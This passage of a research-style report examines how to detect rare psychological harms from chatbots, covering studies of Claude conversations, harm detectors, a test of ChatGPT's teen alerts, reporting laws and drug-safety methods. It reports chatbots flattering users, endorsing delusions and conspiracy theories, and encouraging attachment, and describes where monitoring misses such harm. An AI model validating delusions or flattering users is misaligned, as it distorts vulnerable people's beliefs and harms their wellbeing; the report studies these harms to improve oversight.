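Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Clio for the largest published study of this kind. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week, and had a model rate each for its potential to lead the user to false beliefs, to value judgments that aren't really their own, or to actions they wouldn't endorse. They call this "disempowerment potential". The ratings describe how a conversation could affect the user, because the transcript rarely shows the actual effect.

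The most common form of severe disempowerment potential was distorting the user's view of reality, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In these conversations Claude might, for example, confirm an elaborate story of persecution or a user's claim to a grand spiritual identity. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, which is a marker rather than a failure by the model. Disempowerment potential was more common in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health than in technical ones.

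In a sample of this size, 0.076% is about 1,140 conversations, so chance has little effect on the estimate, but the rater's mistakes could change it substantially. If the rater wrongly rated just 0.05% of ordinary conversations as severe, two thirds of the 1,140 would be false alarms. If it missed half of the real cases, the true rate would be closer to double the estimate.

The figure is also a share of conversations, so the share of users affected could be several times higher.

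Some transcripts showed what happened afterwards. Sharma and colleagues found users who had adopted and acted on conspiracy theories that the model endorsed. Others had sent personal messages that the model wrote for them, and later told it they regretted doing so. These cases are evidence that harm occurs, but they can't show how often, because most people who regret a message have no reason to tell the chatbot.

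The study also covered conversations that users rated thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Users rated those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more favorably than average, much as users in OpenAI's A/B test seemed to like the sycophantic GPT-4o. Such conversations also became more common over the year, particularly after May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues don't conclude that the new models caused the increase. Different people may have begun to leave ratings, or users may have come to trust the chatbot more and tell it more.

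### Why one conversation at a time is not enough

To protect privacy, Sharma and colleagues examined each transcript by itself, which is a serious limitation for detecting harms that build up across conversations. Suppose a user opens a new chat every evening for two months, and each evening the chatbot agrees three times that the neighbours are sending coded messages. A detector that flags only conversations in which the chatbot agrees at least five times would miss this user, even though the chatbot agreed about 180 times in total.

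OpenAI acknowledged in its April post that some risks become clear only over a long conversation or across several. Looking across conversations can help a lot. Suppose one user in 1,000 is becoming dependent on the chatbot, and a detector flags 10% of that person's conversations and 2% of everyone else's. If all users have equally many conversations, only about one flagged conversation in 200 comes from a dependent user.

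Now suppose the developer counts flags over each user's last 60 conversations and looks only at people with six or more. About 56% of the dependent users will reach that number, compared with 0.13% of the others. Dependent users make up 31% of the people selected, about sixty times their share when the developer uses the same weak detector without adding up its flags.

Real data would probably show a smaller gain, because the calculation assumes that false alarms fall on ordinary users at random. A novelist writing about obsessive love will set off the detector repeatedly. If 1% of non-dependent users are flagged as often as dependent ones, the share of correct selections falls from 31% to about 8%. Adding up flags also takes time, since a dependent user in this example needs 60 conversations, on average, to collect six.

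### Measuring what the chatbot does

In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) propose detectors that could supply such flags. They think a company can't observe psychological harm directly, because it depends on the user's circumstances and may develop over many exchanges. Their detectors instead check the chatbot's replies for eight behaviours that could plausibly lead to harm. Four are claims by the chatbot that it is conscious, has emotions, has a body or has lived a human life. The other four are encouraging attachment, presenting itself as better than human company, promising to always agree with the user, and helping the user violate someone else's privacy.

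The best detector works in two stages. A classifier that takes little compute scans every reply, and a language model then judges only the suspicious ones. On a test set with human labels, 86% of the detector's flags were correct, and it found 76% of the true cases, averaged over the eight behaviours. On a random sample of about 10,000 replies from WildChat, the first stage cut calls to the language model by 97%, so a company could run the detector on all its traffic.

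Those accuracy figures come from a test set in which the behaviours were deliberately made common. The behaviours are rare in real use, so a larger share of flags will be wrong. On replies from Replika, a companion chatbot, about 76% of flags were correct for the six behaviours with enough data. On WildChat, the two-stage detector flagged 1.5% of replies and the judge alone flagged only 0.4%, even though a two-stage flag is supposed to require the judge's agreement. Because of this inconsistency, I would not use either figure to estimate how common the behaviours are.

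The behaviours tended to cluster within conversations. In 705 conversations from people who had reported psychological harm, the reply after one that encouraged attachment was 7.3 times as likely as average to encourage it too. For claims of emotion, the factor was 3.6. This doesn't show that the behaviour escalates, because the same pattern would appear if some conversations contained a lot of it throughout.

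Akpinar and colleagues tested for clustering only within conversations, so nobody has yet shown that the method can follow a user over weeks. They also leave the most important step to later work: checking whether people who receive many such replies do worse in life. Until someone does that, a company could reduce the count to zero without knowing whether it had prevented any harm. A chatbot can make a delusion worse without claiming to be conscious or doing any of the other seven things.

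### A test of ChatGPT's alerts to parents

An outsider can test a company's monitoring by creating accounts and writing things that should trigger it. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested ChatGPT's protections for teenagers this way in July and early August 2026. On 18 August, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of extra settings, classifiers and features for accounts that belong, or seem to belong, to people aged 13 to 17. Common Sense Media repeated its tests with the same prompts once its accounts were in the new mode. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published on 7 October, reports the results from more than 4,000 prompts.

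The testers openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, but no parent received an alert. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. The institute concluded that the alerts seem to depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is.

That is what one would expect from a system that adds up weak signals to avoid false alarms. This approach would suit a slowly developing dependence, but it is a poor way to respond to a 14-year-old who writes on the first evening that she wants to die. A sensible system would send an immediate alert for explicit statements and keep a running count of other signals.

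The test used only 13 accounts. None produced an alert, so the 95% upper bound on the chance of an alert is about 21%. The system could still alert one parent in five, but the result isn't compatible with a system that works most of the time. The test may also be somewhat unfair to OpenAI, since most real teenagers have used their accounts for longer than the testers had. OpenAI had written in April that parents may receive alerts in rare cases, after human review, which is a weaker promise than many parents would assume from the word "alert".

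The institute also found that in the new mode, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals it should have given. It fell short of the institute's 95% standard on three of five severe harms. Some protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay. Accounts registered as adult never switched to the teen version during many days of testing, even after the tester said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. Teenagers who lie about their age may therefore get none of the protections, and they would be missing from any statistics on teenage users.

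These tests measure the detector's sensitivity to scripted messages. They can't show how many of the alerts parents receive are false, which only OpenAI could work out. The institute takes money from philanthropists and industry, including makers of some of the products it reviews, but says it has full control over its results.

### What privacy costs, and what detection costs

Better monitoring mostly means keeping more information about people for longer. To find the user who hears three endorsements every evening, a company has to link conversations to an account and store something about that person's mental state for months. A leak, a court order or a curious employee could then expose what people told a chatbot because they didn't want anyone to know.

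Monitoring can also change what it measures. A teenager who learns that ChatGPT might alert a parent may stop mentioning suicide. The company would then count fewer markers and could mistake this for an improvement. Some of these teenagers would talk to a friend instead, but others would tell nobody. Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT what she had told no one else, and it is impossible to know whether she would have done so if she had expected it to alert someone.

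False alarms also cause harm. Only about 8% of alerts from the detector in the earlier example are correct, so about eleven out of twelve would go to the families of people who weren't in danger. An alert could reveal a teenager's sexuality or eating disorder to a parent who reacts badly. This is a reason to have a person review the conversation before an alert is sent, but then a stranger reads it.

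Companies are also making some conversations harder to monitor. During its dispute with The New York Times over access to users' chats, OpenAI announced plans to encrypt messages on users' devices so that not even the company can read them. Fully automated systems would look for safety problems, and only serious misuse and critical risks, such as a threat to someone's life, might reach a small team of reviewers.

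Such a design could still catch an explicit suicide plan. It would be much worse at finding an unfamiliar harm, because people discover new problems by reading conversations that no detector has flagged. Measuring a detector's specificity would also be hard, since reviewers would have to read hundreds of thousands of harmless conversations, and so would replay testing, which needs real conversations.

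Some compromises would preserve most of the benefit. Akpinar and colleagues score only the chatbot's replies, which reduces the need to analyse what users write, and they recommend encrypting the results and deleting them when they are no longer needed. A company could go further by deleting the text and keeping a weekly count of flags for each account. It could also ask volunteers to let it study their conversations and to answer questions about their lives. Volunteers aren't a random sample, but data from a few hundred thousand of them would let the company link conversations to outcomes, which no current method does.

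### What the law requires

Several laws now require AI companies to monitor their products or report incidents. The table shows how these laws would apply if one user died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Would one user's death count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident with a high-risk AI system | 15 days, or 10 for a death | Yes, but most chatbots aren't high-risk systems |
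| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident with one of the most capable general-purpose models | Without undue delay | Possibly |
| California SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days | Almost never |
| New York RAISE Act | A "critical safety incident" | 72 hours | Almost never |
| California SB 243 | Nothing; companies report once a year | Yearly, from July 2027 | No |

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring the monitoring needed to detect rare harms. It obliges providers of high-risk systems to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on a system's performance for as long as it is in use. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to national authorities, including any death or serious harm to a person's health that the system directly or indirectly caused. Providers must report once they establish a reasonable likelihood that the system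 caused the incident or, if someone died, once they suspect that it did.

However, both articles apply only to high-risk systems, which the Act defines mainly by use. The listed uses include hiring, education and credit scoring, but not companionship or everyday conversation. An app that counts as a medical device for treating depression could be covered, but a general chatbot would not be, even if many more depressed people used it. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

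For ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, Article 55 of the EU AI Act matters more. It has applied since August 2025 to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Providers must track serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office. Under the EU's code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, they have 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report serious harm to physical or mental health.

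On paper, a single suicide could require a report. But a company that learns of a death from a lawsuit can argue that the model didn't lead to it, and nobody can prove from a single case that it did. The duty to report also begins only when the company becomes aware of the incident, which gives it little incentive to find out what happens to its users. The reports go to the AI Office, not to the public.

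Reports required by the EU's Digital Services Act mainly cover content moderation, such as removals, complaints and orders from authorities, and contain little information about what happened to users. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* accompanies one such report, covering January to December 2025.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act were written for disasters. SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a listed type, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. Companies must report critical safety incidents, which include harm from such a risk and a few other events, such as the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control that leads to injury or death. If a chatbot contributed to a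 thousand separate suicides, SB 53 would not require a report, because they would not form a single incident of a listed type.

The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). It requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but these incidents, too, concern catastrophic risks. Both laws therefore leave out widespread harm that affects people one at a time.

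Since January 2026, California's SB 243 has required anyone who operates a "companion chatbot" in the state to have a published protocol for preventing it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referrals to crisis services. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. The law's definition of a companion chatbot covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions, which arguably includes general-purpose chatbots with memory. Users injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

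From 1 July 2027, operators must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, describing their protocols and giving the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year. This will be the first regular public count of its kind, but it will be easy to misread because it depends on how many users are in crisis, how many of them the chatbot detects, and how readily it refers people. An operator whose chatbot missed every crisis would report zero referrals. If ChatGPT began to make the one in four referrals that it missed in Common Sense Media's test, its count would rise by a third or more, and readers might wrongly conclude that it had become more dangerous.

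A more useful law would require companies to report the number of users with each marker, the share of those users' conversations in which the model failed, and the error rates of the detectors used to measure both. OpenAI has voluntarily published the first of these once, for its whole user base, but no law requires it to do so again.

### What outside assessors may see and publish

Companies have begun to give some outsiders more access than any law requires. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it would give six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR,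 Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

How much a reader learns depends on the redactions. When METR assessed how fast Anthropic's models were improving, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it might help other developers move faster. That reason would seldom apply to the rate at which a chatbot reinforces delusions. Users' privacy would also be a weak reason to redact that rate, because a figure for the whole user base doesn't identify anyone.

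So far, METR's published reviews under this kind of access have covered catastrophic risks and the pace of AI research. Of the four groups working with OpenAI, Transluce has the most relevant experience because it ran the largest simulated test of psychological harm. Without reading private conversations, an assessor like Transluce could write its own grader, have the company run it on a random sample of live traffic, and publish the share of replies flagged and the grader's error rate on conversations from volunteers. Repeating this after each release would let outsiders check whether the company's own forecasts had been right.

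## How does medicine find rare side effects, and would its methods work for chatbots?

Companies that monitor conversations can see what the chatbot wrote, but they rarely learn what happened to the user. In medicine, hospitals know who fell ill, but researchers have to work out whether a drug or vaccine was responsible. Once a product is on the market, this work is called *pharmacovigilance*. *From Theory to Practice* (2025) describes it as a cycle in which experts collect and assess reports, decide what to do, tell the public and monitor the consequences. In *The Watchtower Imperative*, Williams and Scurrell (2026) consider pharmacovigilance the closest analogue to tracking AI harms that accumulate over months.

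### The rotavirus vaccine

In August 1998, the US Food and Drug Administration licensed RotaShield, the first vaccine sold in the United States against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in young children. In the trials before licensing, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 unvaccinated ones had developed intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one part of the intestine slides into another. The rate was more than twice as high with the vaccine, but six cases are too few to conclude much. Even if the vaccine had no effect on the risk of intussusception, there was a 39% chance that at least five of the six cases would be in the vaccinated group, because that group was larger.

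By July 1999, the national system for reporting vaccine side effects had received 15 reports of intussusception, a type of bowel obstruction, in vaccinated infants. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) calculated that 14 to 16 infants would have had intussusception in the week after a dose even if the vaccine were harmless, given about 1.5 million doses and a background rate of about 51 cases per 100,000 infants a year.

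The reports therefore didn't exceed the expected number. But doctors report only some of the cases they see, and most of these infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose. The CDC recommended suspending the vaccine that month, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October. Murphy and colleagues (2001) later found that an infant's risk was 29 times higher than usual from 3 to 14 days after the first dose. They estimated one extra case for every 4,670 to 9,474 infants vaccinated, and later reviews settled on about one in 10,000.

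The makers of two successor vaccines each ran a trial with more than 60,000 infants. In the trial of RotaTeq, with about 34,000 infants per group, there were six obstructions with the vaccine and five with the placebo within six weeks of any dose. Those totals alone could not rule out a risk like RotaShield's, because they are compatible with an excess of up to about 2.2 per 10,000. But the researchers knew that RotaShield had been most dangerous in the six weeks after the first dose. No vaccinated infant in the RotaTeq trial had an obstruction in that period, so by the rule of three, the risk then was below about 0.9 per 10,000.

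Even these trials were too small to detect the remaining risk. After years of surveillance, the CDC estimates this risk at between one in 20,000 and one in 100,000 infants.

Harm from a chatbot is harder to trace than harm from the RotaShield vaccine. An infant's medical record gave the date of each dose, a scan showed the bowel obstruction, and most of the danger passed within two weeks of a dose. A person may talk to a chatbot every day for a year before anyone notices a delusion, and no medical record shows what the chatbot wrote.

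### Counting reports when nobody knows the number of cases

The first warning about RotaShield after licensing came from *spontaneous reporting*, in which doctors, patients or relatives tell a regulator that they suspect a product of causing harm. In a 2006 review of 37 studies, Hazell and Shakir found that a median of 94% of side effects went unreported. Dividing the number of reports by the number of users therefore doesn't give the rate of harm.

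Regulators partly get around this with *disproportionality analysis*, which compares the mix of complaints about one product with the mix about all the others. Suppose a regulator has received 1,000 reports about chatbots:

| | Reports of delusions | All other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| All other products | 30 | 770 | 800 |

Delusions make up 20% of the reports about product A but less than 4% of the reports about the others. The usual measure is the reporting odds ratio,

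$$\text{ROR} = \frac{40/160}{30/770} \approx 6.4.$$

Its 95% confidence interval comes from the four counts:

$$\exp\left(\ln 6.4 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{40}+\frac{1}{160}+\frac{1}{30}+\frac{1}{770}}\right) \approx 3.9 \text{ to } 10.6.$$

The whole interval is well above 1, so chance is an unlikely explanation. This is a safety signal, and the regulator should investigate product A. But it doesn't show that A's users are 6.4 times as likely to develop delusions, or even that they are at higher risk.

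Suppose product A has 100 million users and the other products have 20 million combined. Product A then has 0.4 delusion reports per million users, compared with 1.5 for the others. A's odds ratio is high because its users report few other problems.

Publicity can also create a signal. If newspapers have run stories about delusions and product A, relatives may be four times as likely to report a case. Without the publicity there would have been ten reports of delusions instead of 40, and the odds ratio would have been 1.6, with an interval from about 0.8 to 3.4. If every chatbot causes delusions equally often, however, the odds ratio would be close to 1 for all of them, and the regulator would miss the harm unless it also compared chatbots with other kinds of product.

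### Who would report harm from a chatbot?

The Human Line Project, a support group, has collected accounts from people who believe a chatbot damaged their mental health or that of someone they know. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts that the group gathered through its website between August 2025 and February 2026. Ninety-five came from the affected people and 90 from partners, relatives, friends and others.

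A pair of clinically experienced raters read each account. They judged that 102 of the 185 described delusions, and that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of those. Social isolation appeared in 57% of all accounts, relationship breakdown in 33% and job loss in 17%. Four accounts, all second-hand, described a death by suicide. Only about a third of the accounts mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, but others may have left one out.

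The answers depend heavily on who reports. Isolation was 54 percentage points more common in second-hand accounts than in first-hand ones. People in a delusional episode may not recognise what is happening to them, and relatives may write only about the worst cases. The form for relatives also asked directly whether the person had become isolated, which probably prompted some of those reports.

In most of the 86 accounts that dated the start of the harm, it began between April and September 2025. OpenAI released its most sycophantic update to GPT-4o and expanded ChatGPT's memory that April, which suggests these changes may have contributed. But the survey opened in August 2025, and people tend to report recent events, so the peak might reflect the survey's timing instead.

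Morrin and colleagues rightly describe their findings as preliminary signal detection, which doesn't establish how common the harm is or whether chatbots caused it. The 185 accounts in their survey are compatible with very different rates of harm. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users at the time. If one in 10,000 had been harmed in this way, there would have been 90,000 victims, and the survey would have reached about 0.2% of them. If there were only 1,850 victims in the world, it reached a tenth. A disproportionality analysis isn't possible either, because the form asked only about harm to mental health and so collected no other complaints for comparison.

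In the United Kingdom, health workers and the public report suspected side effects to the medicines regulator through the Yellow Card scheme. In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) propose adapting the scheme to cover harm to mental health from AI. They argue that clinicians see patients but cannot inspect the model, developers see conversations but lack clinical training, and regulators have the power to act but lack a signal that harm is occurring. In their plan, clinicians would report cases, researchers and developers would use the reports to find and fix the cause, and regulators would check that the fix had worked.

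Such a scheme needs an agreed definition of a case. Au Yeung and colleagues point out that people already use "AI psychosis" for mania, emotional dependence and even ordinary heavy use. The scheme also needs more detail than "he was using ChatGPT". Au Yeung and colleagues suggest that psychiatrists take a "technological history", asking which systems the patient uses, for how long and at what time of night, whether the patient thinks the AI is sentient, and what happens when they stop. With the patient's consent, the psychiatrist could also read the transcripts. This would be an advantage over investigating a drug's side effects, where doctors can rarely see exactly what the patient took and when.

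The people best placed to report a harm may not know about it. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models, notes that some patients tell their clinicians that they use a chatbot but not what they discuss with it. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at a London emergency department with delusions and hallucinations. Her parents learned about the chatbot only when they confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages from the previous three months, including replies suggesting that she had supernatural powers. Sophie Rottenberg, whose case NPR reported, had told no one but ChatGPT, so nobody else could have reported the problem while she was alive.

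Relatives will probably supply many of the reports. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a Danish psychiatrist who warned in 2023 that chatbots might worsen delusions, has heard especially from users' relatives, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. A reporting system that relied on relatives would miss people who live alone, who may also be the most likely to depend on a chatbot.

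### Looking for signals on social media

People who would never fill in a regulator's form may still describe their experience online. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. The model selected about 575,000 posts as describing harm from AI or serious worry about it, then sorted them into 12 categories and 47 subcategories, which it created from the posts instead of taking them from an existing list.

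This approach can find harms that nobody thought to ask about. One such harm, which grew over the period, was grief after a company discontinued an AI companion. A developer that withdraws a sycophantic model to protect some users may hurt others who are attached to it. Testing the new model's replies would not reveal this.

The counts are much less reliable than the categories. Two researchers checked 50 posts that the filter had selected and 50 that it had rejected. They found that 70% of the selected posts were relevant, which implies that more than 170,000 of the 575,000 selected posts were not. They also reported that the filter caught 97% of relevant posts, but that figure applies to a sample with equal numbers of selected and rejected posts. In the full collection, the filter rejected about nine times as many posts as it selected. One of the 50 rejected posts was relevant. At that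 rate, the filter would have missed roughly 100,000 relevant posts in the full collection and caught nearer 80% of them. This estimate is very uncertain because it is based on one post.

Reddit's users are also disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, and a single popular post can prompt hundreds of others. Rowe and colleagues treat the posts as early warnings that need investigation by other methods. That seems about right. A developer could notice a sudden rise in posts about one product weeks before the first case report.

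### Searching health records

Spontaneous reporting depends on someone deciding to report a case. In *active surveillance*, researchers search for cases, usually by linking health records to records of who received which product. The American Vaccine Safety Datalink, for example, combines the records of several large healthcare organisations. Each week, its researchers can compare the number of cases after a new vaccine with the expected number, using a sequential test to limit false alarms.

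In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google, think complaints and reports of serious incidents are unlikely to be enough for monitoring AI in health. They ideally want monitoring to include users' health outcomes, but warn that separate organisations hold the data. A hospital can look up a patient's prescriptions but not their ChatGPT account. So far, researchers have had to search clinical notes for chance mentions of chatbots.

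The largest such search covered 215,712 patients who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. The researchers classified 28 of them, or about one in 7,700, as having psychosis linked to chatbot use, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). The chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 64% of these cases and had rarely set off new ones.

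The study's preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, describes 45 other patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned AI. Of these, 17 seemed to use it neutrally, and 28 had delusions about AI but no documented use of a chatbot. People with psychosis have long had delusions about the technology of their time, and someone who believes that ChatGPT is sending them messages may have got the idea from the news rather than from using it. But 61% of the patients whose illness was linked to chatbot use were diagnosed with a first episode of psychosis, compared with 29% of those who only had delusions about AI.

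Of the 28 linked cases, 24 appeared after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The researchers connect this with the model's sycophancy, but the evidence is weak. The period after the release made up 57% of the study, so an even spread would have put about 16 of the 28 cases there. The other eight could be due to the enormous growth in chatbot use over those years and to psychiatrists becoming more likely to ask about it.

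Aarhus University's *New research* describes a similar search in Denmark, where Østergaard's team checked the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings of both. They found 38 patients whose notes were compatible with harm from a chatbot, including 11 with delusions and six with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The notes of 32 patients described apparently constructive uses, such as seeking company or information about an illness.

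Delusions linked to chatbots appear in the records of about 1.3 psychiatric patients per 10,000 at Vanderbilt and 2.0 in Denmark. The rates are similar, but both depend on what clinicians chose to write down. If clinicians asked only one patient in ten about chatbots, the real numbers could be far higher. Østergaard told NR Times that growing awareness among staff probably explains part of the rise in such notes, and that the cases found so far are "the tip of the iceberg". But a patient whose notes mention a chatbot might have been ill even without it.

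Neither study compares chatbot users with similar people who don't use them, so neither can estimate excess risk. Two further projects may help somewhat. South London and Maudsley, a large mental health trust in the British health service, has registered a study of how often its records mention chatbots, which patients use them, and whether use appears linked to symptoms in people with psychosis. According to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, researchers at UCSF and Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records. That would link chats to treatment records for people who are already ill, but not for users who stay well.

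### What counts as exposure?

To calculate a drug's risk, researchers compare people who took it with people who didn't. For chatbots, the equivalent of taking the drug could be having an account, using the chatbot for emotional support, or talking to it for three hours every night. Almost everyone in some age groups has an account. Emotional support is also a broad definition, since *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites estimates that roughly 25% to 50% of people use chatbots for their mental health. Long nightly use is probably the most relevant to delusions, but only the company knows which users talk to its chatbot that much.

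When nearly everyone uses a product, many people will fall ill while using it by coincidence. Suppose 30 people in 100,000 have a first psychotic episode each year, roughly in line with published estimates. Among a billion chatbot users, 300,000 a year, or about 5,800 a week, would have one even if chatbots had no effect. Many of them would have been talking to a chatbot just before they fell ill, and some of their chat logs would look alarming because they were already becoming delusional.

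Age makes the comparison harder. Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* cites figures from RAND, a research institute, showing that 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21 ask AI for mental health advice, compared with 13% of those aged 12 to 21. Psychosis also most often begins between 18 and 21. A study that ignored age would therefore find more psychosis among people who ask AI for advice, even if the advice had no effect on psychosis. Researchers can adjust for age easily enough, but loneliness, insomnia and cannabis use are much harder to measure.

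It is also unclear how long a person remains at risk after using a chatbot. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. In the 64 accounts in Morrin and colleagues' study that gave a length of use, the median was 12 months. At the rate OpenAI updated GPT-4o, someone who used it for 12 months would have talked to about five versions. Tracing harm to one version would be like tracing a side effect to one batch of a medicine when the patient had taken five batches in turn.

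### When the illness comes before the chatbot

People often start using a treatment because they are getting worse. Simon and colleagues (2006) studied antidepressants in American health records and found that patients were most likely to attempt suicide in the month before they started the drug. Naively comparing these patients with people who never took antidepressants would make the drugs look dangerous. A chatbot that people turn to in a crisis could look dangerous for the same reason.

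The resulting error can be very large. Suppose that 300 out of a million people develop psychosis in a year, that chatbots have no effect on this, and that 5% of healthy people use chatbots heavily. But in the weeks before a first episode, people sleep badly and look for explanations, so 30% of those about to fall ill become heavy users.

| | People | Cases of psychosis | Cases per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
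| Heavy users | 50,075 | 90 | 18.0 |
| Everyone else | 949,925 | 210 | 2.2 |

Heavy users are eight times as likely to develop psychosis, although the chatbot harmed nobody. More data would only make this estimate more precise.

Julia Sheffield, one of the Vanderbilt researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in early psychosis are "hungry for answers" and need to make sense of what is happening to them. That need would explain why so many of the Vanderbilt cases were first episodes. Her account is consistent with reverse causation, in which psychosis leads people to use chatbots. It is also consistent with real harm, because a chatbot that agrees with a frightened person's first explanation may turn a passing suspicion into a fixed belief.

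### Comparing people with themselves

Researchers can deal with differences between people by comparing each person with themselves at another time. In a *self-controlled case series*, they study only people who had the outcome and check whether it occurred more often in the period after exposure than at other times. This removes the effect of anything about a person that stays the same, such as genes, family history or a long-standing diagnosis. Murphy and colleagues used this design for one of their analyses of RotaShield.

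Suppose 120 people enter hospital with a first psychotic episode during one year, and each of them had eight weeks of heavy chatbot use in that year. If heavy use made no difference, about 18 of the admissions would fall in those weeks. If 40 did, the rate ratio would be

$$\frac{40/8}{80/44} = 2.75,$$

which means that admissions were 2.75 times as frequent in weeks of heavy use as in other weeks.

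The design needs no healthy comparison group, and a few hundred patients who agree to share the dates of their chats could be enough. But it controls only for things that stay the same, and a developing psychosis changes from week to week. If insomnia in the early stage of the illness leads to both the heavy use and the admission, the ratio will be above 1 even if the chatbot has no effect. Researchers could leave out use that began in the month before admission, but early symptoms can last much longer. The standard version of the design also assumes that the outcome doesn't affect later exposure, but a patient in hospital may lose access to their phone.

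Changes that users didn't choose are more informative, because when a company replaces a model overnight, people who are becoming ill get the new version along with everyone else. Researchers could compare hospital admissions among regular users before and after the change. The sycophantic GPT-4o update would have suited this comparison if it had lasted longer than a few days.

### Did the chatbot cause this case?

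Doctors who assess a single report ask whether the problem began after the patient took the drug, went away when the patient stopped, and came back when the patient started again, and whether anything else could explain it. Naranjo and colleagues turned these questions into a points scale in 1981. The scale rates the drug as a definite cause at nine points or more, a probable cause at five to eight, a possible cause at one to four, and a doubtful cause at zero or less. Researchers are now trying to automate such assessments with language models, as in *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* (2026) and *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (2026).

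*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a case that shows how hard these questions are to answer for chatbots. A young woman with no history of psychosis came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot, which encouraged the idea. She recovered in hospital with antipsychotic medication, but the psychosis returned three months later, after she had gone back to intensive chatbot use. When symptoms return on renewed exposure, that is normally among the strongest evidence a single case can offer that the exposure caused them. But she had also stopped the antipsychotic and restarted a prescription stimulant, and either change could have caused the relapse.

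On Naranjo's scale, the case gets two points because the psychosis followed the chatbot use and one because doctors confirmed the psychosis, and it loses one because there are other explanations. The total of two makes the chatbot a possible cause. Counting the recovery and the relapse as effects of the chatbot adds three points, which makes it a probable cause. The rating therefore depends on whether the chatbot caused these changes, which the scale is supposed to help determine.

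Other published cases have similar complications. The patient in Shah and Morrin (2026), *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, had taken substances that can cause mania on their own, and the chatbot then reinforced his delusions and contradicted medical advice. Aquilina's 13-year-old patient had a fever and a racing heart and had not slept for a week, so her doctors also had to look for a physical illness. In both cases, the chatbot could have made the episode longer or more dangerous without starting it. A regulator that asked only whether the chatbot caused the illness would miss that kind of harm.

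To judge whether something causes harm in a population, epidemiologists often use a list of considerations that Austin Bradford Hill published in 1965. They include how strong the association is, whether it is consistent across studies, whether the exposure came before the harm, whether a larger dose has a larger effect, whether there is a plausible mechanism, and whether experiments support it. For chatbots, there is good evidence of a plausible mechanism, since tests show that models sometimes endorse delusions. Evidence on the order of events is poor because nobody has followed a large group of people from before they started using chatbots. No experiment has been large enough to measure effects on psychosis or suicide.

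### How large an effect could have gone unnoticed?

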